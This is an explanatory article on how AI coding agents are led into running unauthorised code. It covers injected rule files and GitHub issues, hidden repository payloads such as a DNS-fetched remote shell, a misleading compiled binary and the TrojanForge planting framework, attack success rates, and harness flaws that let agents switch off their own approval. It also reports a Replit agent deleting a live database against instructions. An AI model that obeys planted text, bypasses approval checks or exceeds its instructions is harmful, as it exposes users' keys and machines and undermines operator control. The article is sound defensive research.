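# Unauthorised code execution through AI agent tools, and the defences against it

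## How AI agents run code, and when running it is unauthorised

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call repeatedly to carry out a task. Many agents have a code-execution tool that lets them run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or whole programs. Programmers use these agents to write and test software, analysts use them to process data, and companies build them into products for their customers. Unauthorised execution happens when an agent runs code that neither its user nor its operator (the person or company that deploys it) asked for or permitted, or code that serves someone with no right to use the machine. The code may copy passwords, install a back door or use the processor to make money for someone else.

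Unauthorised code execution through AI agents is a recent problem because coding assistants have only recently gained the ability to run code. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides these assistants into three generations: tools from 2020 that completed code as the programmer typed, chat assistants from 2022 that wrote code on request, and agents since 2024 that read files and run commands themselves. Before 2024, a person usually had to run the suggested code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the agents of 2026 as installing packages, using the network and pushing code to shared repositories on their own. It adds that many developers switch on a setting that accepts the agent's actions in advance.

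### From request to running process

Suppose a user gives a data-analysis agent a script and asks the agent to test it. When the script starts, it loads a helper file from the same folder. The helper does some ordinary data preparation, but it also starts a long computation unrelated to the data or the test. For now, the example doesn't specify who wrote the helper or whose computer it runs on.

The user's message goes first to the harness, the software that passes text to the model, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. The harness adds its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the earlier conversation, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns text and cannot run anything itself. Its text may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the arguments to give it. Here the tool call is a command to run the script.

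The harness then checks whether the command is permitted. It may refuse the command, ask the user, or allow it because someone approved commands of that kind beforehand. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that existing command-line utilities are appealing to build on because they are well tested and developers do not have to write their own. But approving a utility in advance leaves its options open to outside influence, and a common utility can have hundreds of options, some of which completely change what it does. The example shows a second limit: the harness checks one short command that names the script but not the helper, and the model may never have opened the file.

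The harness then has the operating system start a process, a running instance of a program. That process can start others, called its children, which can start more. By default, a child has the same user identity as its parent and receives a copy of its environment variables, the named settings in which developers often keep access keys. Starting a child takes no new tool call, so an ordinary harness does not repeat its permission check. A child can also outlive its parent, so a computation that the helper launches in the background can keep running after the script finishes normally.

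Finally, the harness adds the script's printed output to the text that the model reads next. The model may then answer the user or make another tool call, which repeats the loop. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the packaged instructions and scripts that agents load to learn a task, identifies this last step as a weakness because the model receives only the script's output and cannot inspect what the script did before acting on the result. In the example, the model receives a table of figures and a message that the test passed, and it accurately reports both to the user while the computation is still running.

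### Whose privileges the process inherits

A new process has the rights of the account that started it, and those rights are usually far wider than the task needs.

On a developer's laptop, an agent runs code under the developer's own account. OWASP's cheat sheet warns that an agent with automatic acceptance switched on operates with the developer's full permissions and little human oversight. A script the agent runs can therefore read other projects, use stored keys and reach the company's internal network, as the developer can. The operating system treats a command the model proposed like one the developer typed, unless the harness puts the process in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach).

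In a build pipeline, the automated system that compiles, tests and publishes software when someone changes it, the process runs under a service account, often with no one watching. The account may hold tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords, for publishing the finished product. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In one, somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. The damage from a stolen release token can spread past the build machine to everyone who installs the package. Tokens can also pass between agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates this with a developer's assistant whose powerful token for the code-hosting site GitHub leaks to a second, less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then asks the second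 agent to make a private repository public, and the leaked token lets it do so. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has real authority but the wrong person directs it.

A hosted code interpreter runs code on the provider's computers, where it cannot reach the user's laptop. The code can reach the files the user has uploaded and anything else the provider has not closed off. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes ChatGPT's interpreter as it stood in 2024, with uploaded files in a single default folder inside a sandbox. Operators who build their own interpreters can leave much more exposed. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant whose code interpreter ran in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of its host machine. The team showed that an attacker could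 use the interpreter to read credential files if someone had mistakenly made the host folder containing them visible inside the container. The attacker could also use it to query the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives a virtual machine information about itself, and obtain the access token of the machine's service account. With that token, an attacker can impersonate the agent to other cloud services. Unit 42 ran the same attacks on two agent frameworks and attributed the results to configuration and design rather than to flaws in either framework.

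### Who asked, who permitted, who benefits

The same program can be a legitimate job on one computer and theft on another, so inspecting the code alone cannot show whether running it was authorised. Knowing who asked for the code to run, who permitted it, and who benefits from it is usually enough to decide.

A user who asks for a test also authorises whatever the test reasonably involves, including many processes the user could not name, but not a long computation unrelated to the test. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns the question of authorisation into an audit rule. The auditor starts from the tool call and traces the command back to the source of its content and forward to its effects. The rule has three conditions: the call's parameters could do dangerous things beyond the expected input, their content came from an untrusted source "rather than explicit user authorization",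 and the effects appear in the system. This works well when a web page supplied the command. It works less well in the running example, where the user explicitly authorised the script without knowing what the helper would add to it, so an auditor who stops at the tool call will find only that a user requested it.

Permission is a separate matter, partly because the user and the operator can permit different things. A company may let its staff run analyses on a shared server but forbid jobs that last all night, and an employee cannot override that rule by clicking "allow". Passing a permission check is also weak evidence that a command was authorised. If the harness allows every command of a certain kind, someone has approved that kind of command, but perhaps no one has considered the specific command being run.

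The question of who benefits matters most when the answers to the first two questions look innocent. Suppose the user wrote the helper and the agent runs on a provider's machine. The user asked for the computation and the harness allowed it. But the provider offered the processor time for data analysis, and the user is using it for something else, getting the result while the provider pays.

Unauthorised execution can also happen without a beneficiary or even an attacker. Kumar and colleagues include a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and against repeated instructions, which benefited nobody. In 92 of their 487 records no adversary supplied a trigger, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. The records cover only disclosed cases, and some concern physical machines rather than software agents, so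 these figures are not a failure rate. The helper in the example could likewise be an accident, such as a colleague's forgotten simulation. It would still be using the machine without anyone's permission, and a limit on running time would still stop it.

### Attacks on the user and attacks on the operator

When there is an attacker, it matters a great deal whether they are the agent's end user or someone who supplies outside material that the agent processes. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for prompt injection, the practice of feeding a model instructions that displace its proper ones. It calls an attack by the end user direct injection and one by the supplier of outside material indirect injection.

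A third party needs little access to attack the user. Maloyan and Namiot rank such attackers by what they can do. The weakest can only place text where an agent may read it, such as in a comment on a public repository. A stronger one can publish tools or skills for agents to install, and the strongest can also interfere with network traffic. None of them can change the agent's standing instructions or reach the user's computer except through the agent. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that comments posted under a GitHub issue, a public report of a bug or request, led three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to run an attacker's code on the developer's own machine. The injected text proposed a command that looked like a fix for the reported problem. The attack exploited the agents' reliance on information about where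 text came from to decide what to trust.

In the other threat model, the user attacks the provider or operator whose machine the agent controls. Unit 42 describes its interpreter attacks this way, with the assistant's end users as attackers and its owner as the victim. These users do not need to plant a comment for the agent to read, because it already takes requests from them. The two models can overlap, as when a hosted assistant reads a poisoned web page and Unit 42 counts both the users and the owner among the victims.

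The right defences depend on who wrote the helper. If a stranger wrote it, the user is a victim who may be able to stop it, since they might well refuse if a prompt asks whether to start a long background job. If the user wrote it to get free computing from a provider, the prompt is useless because the user would approve the job. The provider then needs limits that the user cannot change, such as caps on processor time. A product that lets the public run code through an agent has to plan for both cases.

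### Payloads in code and payloads in words

The payload is the part of an input that does what the attacker wants, and it can take two forms. A code payload is a program, or part of one, and takes effect when a machine runs it. An instruction payload is text addressed to the model, and takes effect when the model follows it.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* distinguishes planted instructions from code payloads by where they act. Instructions act within the model's context, the text available to it, whereas a bundled script acts outside it. The helper file is a code payload in this sense, so it does not have to deceive the model. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would still start the computation, because the user did ask it to run the script.

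Maloyan and Namiot point out that traditional security keeps instructions apart from data, while a language model processes both through the same neural pathway. This makes instruction payloads possible, because a sentence in a document that the user wanted summarised can work as a command. An instruction payload need not contain any code. In Unit 42's interpreter attacks, the attacker described in words what to look for, and the agent wrote and ran the code to find it, so a scanner looking for malicious files would have had nothing to scan beforehand.

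Attackers also combine the two forms. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes skills whose written instructions direct the agent to download a program from an outside address and run it. Once started, the program can run without further input from the model.

### OWASP's category, and its neighbours

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical security risks of AI agents. The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". In January 2026, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, presented its release-candidate wording. Under that definition, a crafted prompt or a poisoned input leads the agent to write unsafe code, run shell commands or carry out deserialization. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, and hidden code can run in the process.

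The two nearest entries are ASI01, agent goal hijack, and ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. In a goal hijack, attackers use the agent's natural-language input to change what it is trying to do. A supply-chain compromise affects something the agent loads and trusts, such as a poisoned or impersonated tool. For their catalogue, Kumar and colleagues set the minimum evidence needed to apply each entry. ASI01 requires evidence that an attacker's content redirected the agent's objective, decisions or actions. ASI04 requires evidence of a hostile or tampered component, and ASI05 requires evidence that code or a command reached "a path that should not have been executable".

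The three entries concern different parts of an event: the agent's aim, the origin of a component, and what ran. An attack can involve one without the others. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) give EchoLeak as their example of goal hijack. In EchoLeak, a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the attacker having to run a program on the victim's machine. Their example for ASI05 is an attack on Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent. As Sotiropoulos describes it, the agent visited a web page during a routine task, followed instructions there to download and run a script, and so ran the attacker's commands inside its container. Those commands then exploited misconfigurations to break out onto the host machine.

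But the Auto-GPT case would also count as goal hijack, because the page redirected the agent before anything ran. Such overlap is common. Of the 451 records that Kumar and colleagues could place in OWASP's scheme, 350 have more than one of its codes.

ASI05 also differs slightly from unauthorised execution. Under the wording Sotiropoulos presented, ASI05 requires a crafted prompt or a poisoned input. Consistent with this, OWASP's announcement lists the Replit deletion under a different heading, "Rogue Agents". The running example is harder to classify. It fits the wording because the helper is a poisoned input that leads to execution. But running the script was the task, so the computation started along a path that was meant to be executable, and it might not count as ASI05 under the test that Kumar and colleagues apply. If the helper came from a third party, ASI04 would fit more easily.

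## Harmful code hidden in scripts and repositories

In the running example, the agent starts a long computation because neither the user nor the model has read the helper file. Coding agents are often in a similar position when a user asks them to test a project or install unfamiliar software. They run code from a repository (the shared store of a project's files and their history), and much of that code may run before the model has read it.

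### What the agent does not see before it runs code

A short command can run far more code than it names. For example, a command that tests a project starts a test program, which loads the project's files, which load others, and any of them can contain code that runs as soon as the file is loaded. A large project may have thousands of files, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent therefore tends to open only the files that look relevant to its task, so the command can run code the agent hasn't read.

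Compiled programs are harder to check. A compiler turns the source code programmers write into a binary, a file of machine instructions. An agent can disassemble a binary, converting it into a readable but very low-level listing. This listing lacks most of the names and comments that explain the source code. The reader has to rely on clues such as fragments of text left inside the program, which its maker could have chosen to mislead.

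A script can download a program and run it immediately, so an agent that reads the script sees only the download command and not the program's code. Whoever controls the download address can also serve a harmless file during a check and a harmful one later.

Even code that a model has read in full can be hard to judge. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested how agents that write and run code handle 25 kinds of risky operation. Reading sensitive files looks much like ordinary development work, and the agents were worse at blocking it than at blocking the outright deletion of files.

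Running the code does little to fill these gaps, since the model gets back only the printed output, which the program's author controls.

### Code fetched during setup

A demonstration from June 2026 used code that arrived only at run time. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe a repository they built for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. The repository is for an imaginary software platform. A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get the project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the software and tries to use it. The software stops with an error message that includes the command needed to initialise it first.

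Claude Code ran that command, as many programmers would have done. The command started a script that looked up what seemed to be a configuration value in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, which can also hold short text. The script then ran the text as a command. This opened a remote connection that let the attacker type commands on the developer's machine with the developer's rights, which was enough to copy access keys or install a lasting back door. Meanwhile the developer's terminal showed two ordinary messages, that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

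The final payload was outside the repository, and the attacker could change it at any time by editing the DNS record. But the script that ran whatever the record contained was in the repository, in plain text, and a careful reader could have objected to that step without knowing what the record would contain. Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository contained no malicious code, which is true only of the payload. Their conclusion that no scanner would ever catch the attack goes further than the evidence, since the demonstration did not test any scanner. The demonstration was also reported without a model version or a count of attempts, so it shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

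They advise the makers of agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the fetched part is difficult because the attacker can change it after the user looks and before the script runs. The harness would have to keep the copy it displayed and run that one. Neither the 0DIN post nor SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* includes a response from Anthropic.

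Attackers already target human developers with repositories that fetch and run code. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in which several repositories abused an automation feature of Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. When a developer opened the project and marked it as trusted, the editor ran a script that downloaded and executed more code. The 0DIN demonstration used the agent's routine error handling, rather than the editor's automation, to run the code.

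### A compiled program with misleading source code

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack that works when a user asks an agent to check someone else's code for vulnerabilities, a use that AI companies advertise. Their *Exploit Brief* for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, calls the attack Friendly Fire.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. One was a malicious compiled program. Beside it they put the source code of a different, harmless program with a matching name. Another was a script that appeared to run standard code checks but also started the compiled program. They recommended the script in a short passage added to the project's introductory document. Nothing in geopy itself used these files. The researchers then asked the agent to test the library's security.

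The agent found the recommendation, inspected the script and the program, and judged both safe. It then ran the script as part of the review the user had asked for. The researchers had noticed that Claude Code often disassembles a binary before running it, so they made the compiled program superficially resemble the harmless source file. The check therefore seemed to confirm that the program had been compiled from that file. But reading the source file could only show what that file did. To verify that the program came from it, the agent would have needed to compile the source itself or have a signature from an issuer it had reason to trust.

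The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the others. They report repeating it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. Both agents were in a mode where an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. The Hacker News (2026) notes that users have to switch these modes on, that the tested setup had no sandbox between the command and the host machine, and that nobody had reported the attack being used in the wild. Milanov and Khlaaf ended the demonstration once the program had run, and did not try to gain further privileges or reach other machines.

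Some agents catch cruder attempts. When the maintainer of another library planted a plain instruction to delete code, Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not. Asking a model to look for hidden instructions can also fail. Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection attempts in the altered library, and neither found any.

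The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

The AI Now researchers Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that changes to the model cannot fix the flaw, and they advise against giving untrusted data to any agent that can execute arbitrary code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees about the model but disputes that the finding undermines AI's role in defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a particular arrangement, in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to guard it. The experiment fits this narrower reading better, because it tested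 only that arrangement. Milanov and Khlaaf answer that sandboxes fail too, and cite two flaws disclosed in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026. But they did not try to escape from a sandbox, so their evidence against a well-isolated review agent is indirect.

### Placing payloads where the agent will run them

Hall and Engelbrecht, like the AI Now researchers, chose by hand where to put the code and how to disguise it. Yang, Hou and colleagues automated both choices with a framework called TrojanForge in *Trojan Horse* (October 2026).

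TrojanForge starts with a harmless repository and an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug. It has the target agent do the task, records the commands the agent runs, and uses a language model to work out which parts of the code those commands reach. A second agent then reviews these parts, assuming the repository contains malicious code, and ranks them by how suspicious they look. TrojanForge plants the payload in the parts ranked least suspicious, under several disguises, and has the target agent do the task again. If the agent catches every version, TrojanForge uses the agent's recorded reasoning to design the next batch. It also saves successful disguises to reuse on other repositories.

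The researchers collected 136 repositories in nine programming languages and tried four payloads: sending data to an outside address, deleting files, replacing security settings with the attacker's values, and planting a back door. An attack counted as successful only if a fixed check found that the payload had taken effect. They attacked Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's harness with V4-Flash, and OpenClaw with GLM-5.2.

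TrojanForge succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or 72%. Its success rate was 96% for back doors, 79% for altered settings, and slightly more than half for theft and deletion. The rate was lowest against Claude Code, at 65%, compared with 73% to 75% for the other three.

These percentages count a case as a success if any of several tries worked. The framework needed 3,855 trials, about ten for each repository it managed to poison. A victim's agent would normally encounter only the finished version, so the figures describe an attacker who can practise on the same agent beforehand, which is realistic for commercial products that anyone can buy. Without the practice, the attack mostly failed. When the researchers put the payload in a random place with a single disguise, DeepSeek's agent let through 2.9% of the thefts and none of the deletions, compared with 76.5% and 44.1% under the full method.

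An attacker may not need to test an attack on the victim's agent first. Yang and colleagues replayed the 384 poisoned repositories, a benchmark called TrojanBench, on other combinations of harness and model. Data theft still worked in 59% of replays and deletion in 63%, but altered settings and back doors worked in only 44% and 36%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to payloads that depend on how a particular agent reads and edits the code. Attacks that had beaten Claude Code, the most resistant target, transferred best. Thefts designed against it succeeded on the other three harnesses 79% of the time on average, whereas thefts designed elsewhere succeeded on Claude Code only 32% of the time.

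### Whether more capable models are safer

A more capable model should be better at reading code, and therefore at spotting a payload or a program that doesn't match its source. But it may also be better at following instructions, including an attacker's, and at completing enough of a task to reach the step where the payload runs. Measurements are needed to determine whether greater capability raises or lowers the overall risk.

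In CIBER, Ba and colleagues tested six models from an older generation with two code interpreters. They built 57,000 tests from 25 scenarios in RedCode, a benchmark of risky code that Guo and colleagues published in 2024. They delivered the attacks in four ways: in the user's request, in the code or results passing through the agent's tools, in a forged conversation history, and as a hidden trigger in the agent's standing instructions. They scored each test by checking for real effects inside an isolated container, such as a changed file or a new process. This check matters because an agent can refuse in words and still run the code.

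Three of the models ran on Open Interpreter, which places no safety filter between the model and the machine. Attacks written in ordinary language succeeded 63.2% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 69.3% against the more capable GPT-4o and 48.0% against the newer GPT-5-mini. Ba and colleagues argue from the first two figures that stronger instruction following can make a model more vulnerable.

Their breakdown supports this for only one kind of attack. Attacks that planted a trigger in the standing instructions succeeded 28.5% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.3% against GPT-4o, which recognised and obeyed the trigger far more often. Across the other attacks, GPT-4o was slightly safer overall. It did better against forged histories, about the same against manipulated tool results, and 2.8 percentage points worse against malicious requests from the user, a gap that chance could explain.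 Someone who plants code in a repository cannot normally edit the agent's standing instructions, so the finding has limited relevance to hidden payloads.

GPT-5-mini, which had the better result, also refused more of the attacks (22.5%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4o and 1.1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo). Ba and colleagues take this as a sign that sufficient scale can protect a model. But GPT-5-mini is the small version of its generation, so a change in training is at least as likely an explanation.

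TrojanBench gives newer figures, and its attacks are much closer to the running example. The table shows how often the replayed attacks worked on each of 12 models. It leaves out the repositories that TrojanForge designed against the harness in question, because they would unfairly count against that harness's default model. Each figure averages the rates that Yang and colleagues report for the four payloads and the three remaining sources of attacks.

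| Harness | Model | Average success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash-Vis-Exp | 32.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 5 | 30.1% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 29.1% |
| Claude Code | Opus 5 | 27.1% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.2 | 55.7% |
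| OpenClaw | GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.9% |
| OpenClaw | GLM-5.3 | 28.4% |

The attack success rate fell by half from GLM 5.2 to GLM 5.3, but the other families showed no such improvement. V4-Pro did worse than V4-Flash, and Opus 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol as its most advanced model for cybersecurity, according to SecurityWeek, but the attacks worked on it almost as often as on Luna, so its skill at security work evidently gave it little extra protection.

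The choice of model still mattered more than the choice of harness. When Yang and colleagues changed the model inside a fixed harness, the success rate moved by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness around a fixed model moved it by at most 9. They advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools, and vendors to invest in the model rather than in the harness alone. The first recommendation follows from the data, but the second is less well supported because the experiment compared four existing products and did not test what stricter limits around the model could achieve.

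An attack can fail simply because the agent happens to do the task in a way that never reaches the payload, so a low success rate may partly reflect an agent's working habits rather than its vigilance. The rates are also higher than an average poisoned repository would produce, since every attack in TrojanBench had already succeeded against at least one agent.

The AI Now experiment shows why reading code more carefully may not be enough to protect an agent. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the compiled program did not match its supposed source. Both models ran the program anyway. Mahammadli's explanation is that a more capable and compliant agent can be better at executing whatever instruction reaches it. Alternatively, the models may have treated the mismatch as one more finding for the security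 review rather than a reason to stop. In the 0DIN attack, agents had less evidence beforehand, because even a perfect reading would have found only a script that runs whatever an outside record contains. To be safe, an agent would have to refuse such scripts without knowing whether the record was harmful, and so would sometimes refuse legitimate installers that work in the same way.

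## Hidden instructions that make an agent issue harmful commands

An attacker can leave a request in ordinary language where an agent will read it, instead of planting a program. In this form of indirect prompt injection, the model treats the request as part of its task and writes the harmful command itself.

### How planted text becomes a command

Suppose the user of the data-analysis agent downloads a rule file, which contains project notes that coding tools add to the model's input. Most of the notes concern naming and formatting, but one is an instruction to collect the access keys on the machine before starting work. The user then asks the agent to tidy up the code, and the harness passes the rule file to the model along with that request. Rule files are supposed to contain instructions, so this one doesn't obviously look out of place. The model works out which command would find keys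 on that computer and sends it to the harness as a tool call.

Agents usually have to fetch issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and web pages before reading them, but they do so readily. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* quotes the standing instructions that the AI code editor Cursor gave its model in 2025, which described issues and pull requests as useful and told the model to look them up. On many public repositories, anyone can open an issue.

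The helper file in the running example took effect through a command that the user had requested. A planted instruction needs its own tool call, which the harness can refuse or ask the user about. But a planted instruction also helps the attacker, because the agent searches for the victim's access keys, as in Unit 42's interpreter attacks, and the attacker doesn't need to know where they are kept.

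### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often planted instructions work. It focused on rule files, which developers share freely. The researchers took five from an online collection that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, and paired them with five real projects of 1,400 to 10,000 lines, in languages including TypeScript, Python and C++.

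The AIShellJack test framework takes its attacks from a public library of small tests that security teams run to check whether their monitoring detects an intrusion. Each test corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The researchers removed openly hostile wording and kept a neutral description of each action, usually without the command itself, to produce 314 payloads covering 70 techniques. They presented every payload as a debugging step that had to be completed before other work.

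A program then opened the editor, loaded a project with its altered rule file, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules, and recorded every command the agent ran. In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model for the user, the attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time, depending on the project.

These averages combine very different actions. Payloads that only explored the machine, for example by listing its settings, worked 91.1% of the time. The rate was 68.2% for accessing passwords and keys, 62.7% for making changes meant to survive a restart, and 55.6% for sending data out, though this last category had only nine payloads. The most damaging attacks therefore worked less often than the headline range suggests, though still more than half the time.

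The researchers also ran all 314 payloads on the TypeScript project with two named models, in Cursor and in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant built into Visual Studio Code.

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically | 83.4% | no such mode |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

(The paper's breakdown of outcomes lists 73.9% for Gemini in Cursor instead of 76.8%.) Moving Gemini from one editor to the other changed the rate by more than 30 points. In the TrojanBench experiments on hidden code, changing the harness around a fixed model changed the rate by at most 9 points. The difference may arise because planted instructions depend on how the harness presents a rule file to the model, whereas hidden code runs whenever the agent reaches it. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

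The researchers also could not tell from their data how often an agent recognised an attack. Copilot with Gemini ignored the payload and ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of its tests. When attacks failed with Claude 4 Sonnet, it was more often because the agent ran no commands at all. Either result could mean that the model recognised the attack or that it simply did something else, and the researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning in bulk. In one case they did examine, Cursor with Gemini warned that a planted change to the machine's login rules was sensitive and asked the user to review the commands, but still prepared them.

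Some agents also found their own ways to carry out the attacker's request, where a fixed script would have stopped if its first guess was wrong. When a payload asked for cloud access keys, Cursor in automatic mode searched the whole disk, narrowed the search to users' home folders, and then listed the folder where such keys are normally stored.

### What the AIShellJack figures measure

The researchers configured both editors to run commands without approval, which they defend as common practice. The rates therefore apply to developers who have turned approval off and have already imported the poisoned file, and do not measure how often developers fall victim.

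Each test ran only once. With 314 payloads, chance would typically move an average rate by no more than about five percentage points either way. Results for single techniques are less reliable, because some techniques had only one or two payloads.

The success criterion was also generous, because an attack counted if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if the action never finished. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was right 99.1% of the time and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had completed the intended action. If that share held across all the results, counting only completed actions would lower Cursor's range of attack success rates to roughly 60% to 75%.

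A smaller experiment with 20 payloads shows how much depended on the attacker's framing. Between 15 and 19 of the attacks worked whatever the user asked for, even when the request only concerned the project's introductory document. But when the researchers stopped describing the planted step as compulsory, none of the 20 attacks worked in one version and only one worked in another. The agents of 2025 evidently did not obey just any text they read. The main results therefore describe one framing that happened to work, and a different one could have given very different numbers.

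Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker does not need automatic approval. In a further 314 tests, they had the planted text ask the agent to write the harmful action into the project's main program instead of running it directly. The resulting code contained the harmful pattern in 88.2% of the tests. A developer who later ran the program would also run the attack, without any approval prompt from the agent. The researchers did not test whether developers would notice the harmful code before running the program.

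The product tests date from mid-2025, and the models named are now several generations old, so the percentages should not be read as current. The same kind of attack still worked in 2026, when comments planted on GitHub issues led coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### Removing the approval step

AIShellJack left open whether an attacker could succeed against someone who keeps the approval step on. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined this question in eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld while the vendors dealt with their reports. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the agents' code where they could. With default settings and no user approval, they ran commands of their choice in five agents and could steal files from anywhere on the machine in four.

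All eight agents had at least one route through which planted text could reach the model. All of them loaded rule files from the project folder, and seven did so without notifying the user. Three always gave the model a list of the project's files, so an attacker who controlled a third-party component could hide an instruction in a file name, and it would reach the model even if nobody opened the file.

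The next step depended on flaws in the harness. One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that the agent itself could edit. An attacker could therefore use text on a web page to instruct the agent to turn approval off and then run a command. Another agent relied on the model to mark which commands needed approval, so an attacker who could influence the model could also influence the mark. A third had approval off by default. Lee and colleagues also found errors in several agents' command filters.

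Data theft could be just as indirect. One agent could read files outside the project without asking permission and draw diagrams that loaded pictures from the internet. Text planted in an issue contained instructions for the agent to read a key and put it in the web address of a picture in a diagram. When the agent displayed the diagram, it sent the key to the attacker's server.

Lee and colleagues reported 15 problems to the vendors, and at the time of writing two had received fixes and official vulnerability numbers. Vendors classed some other findings as intended behaviour. The researchers attribute this largely to their threat model, in which the user starts the attack by fetching the hostile material. They argue that searching the web and copying repositories are normal for developers. This argument is persuasive for web pages and issues, which agents are partly meant to read, but weaker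 for a project folder that the attacker already controls, since such a folder has long been able to harm anyone who runs its code.

*Takedown* reports no success rates, so it establishes that these chains could work but not how often. It also shows that an approval step protects the user only if the agent cannot change the approval setting or make the approval decision itself. *AIShellJack* had to assume that developers had given up this protection, but in several products an attacker could have removed it.

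### A refused command and an accepted package

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers described how they tried to get Cursor to run a harmful command with automatic running switched on. They created an imaginary Python library and opened an issue claiming that one of its features was broken and that a certain command would reproduce the fault. The command downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control.

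Anthropic had released its demonstration computer-use agent with a warning about prompt injection. The agent read the issue from a screenshot and ran the command. Cursor read the same issue as text, warned the user of the risk and refused to run the command.

The researchers then moved the download from the text to the installation script of a harmless-looking package, and opened a pull request that added the package to the library's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it fetched the changes and, to test them, installed the required packages, which gave the attacker control of the machine. Cursor had received no suspicious command to refuse, much as Claude Code encountered only an ordinary setup step in the 0DIN demonstration.

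Cursor may have refused in NVIDIA's demonstration but done poorly in AIShellJack because the two experiments differed in where the text was and what it contained. AIShellJack used rule files, which have more authority than a stranger's issue. Most of its payloads also described an action in neutral terms, while NVIDIA's issue displayed a command that plainly downloaded and ran something. A check that recognises such a command may not recognise a neutral description. NVIDIA's demonstration was a single sequence of attempts with no rates, so it cannot show how reliable Cursor's refusal was.

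NVIDIA advises agent designers to assume that an attacker can control the model's output and therefore everything that follows from it. Under that assumption, refusals help, but the design should not depend on the agent refusing harmful commands.

### Settings that start programs before the first prompt

The attacks so far needed a model to read something and act on it, but some project files take effect without the model. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files that affect a coding agent by what they do: run commands, instruct the model, connect the agent to tools and services, or extend the software with add-ons. The harness automatically follows a settings file, which can run commands, whereas a rule file only instructs the model.

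Check Point Research notes that Claude Code keeps project settings in a file in the repository, so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. The settings can include hooks, which are commands that run at set moments such as the start of a session. Anyone who can change the file can therefore set a command to run for everyone who opens the project in Claude Code.

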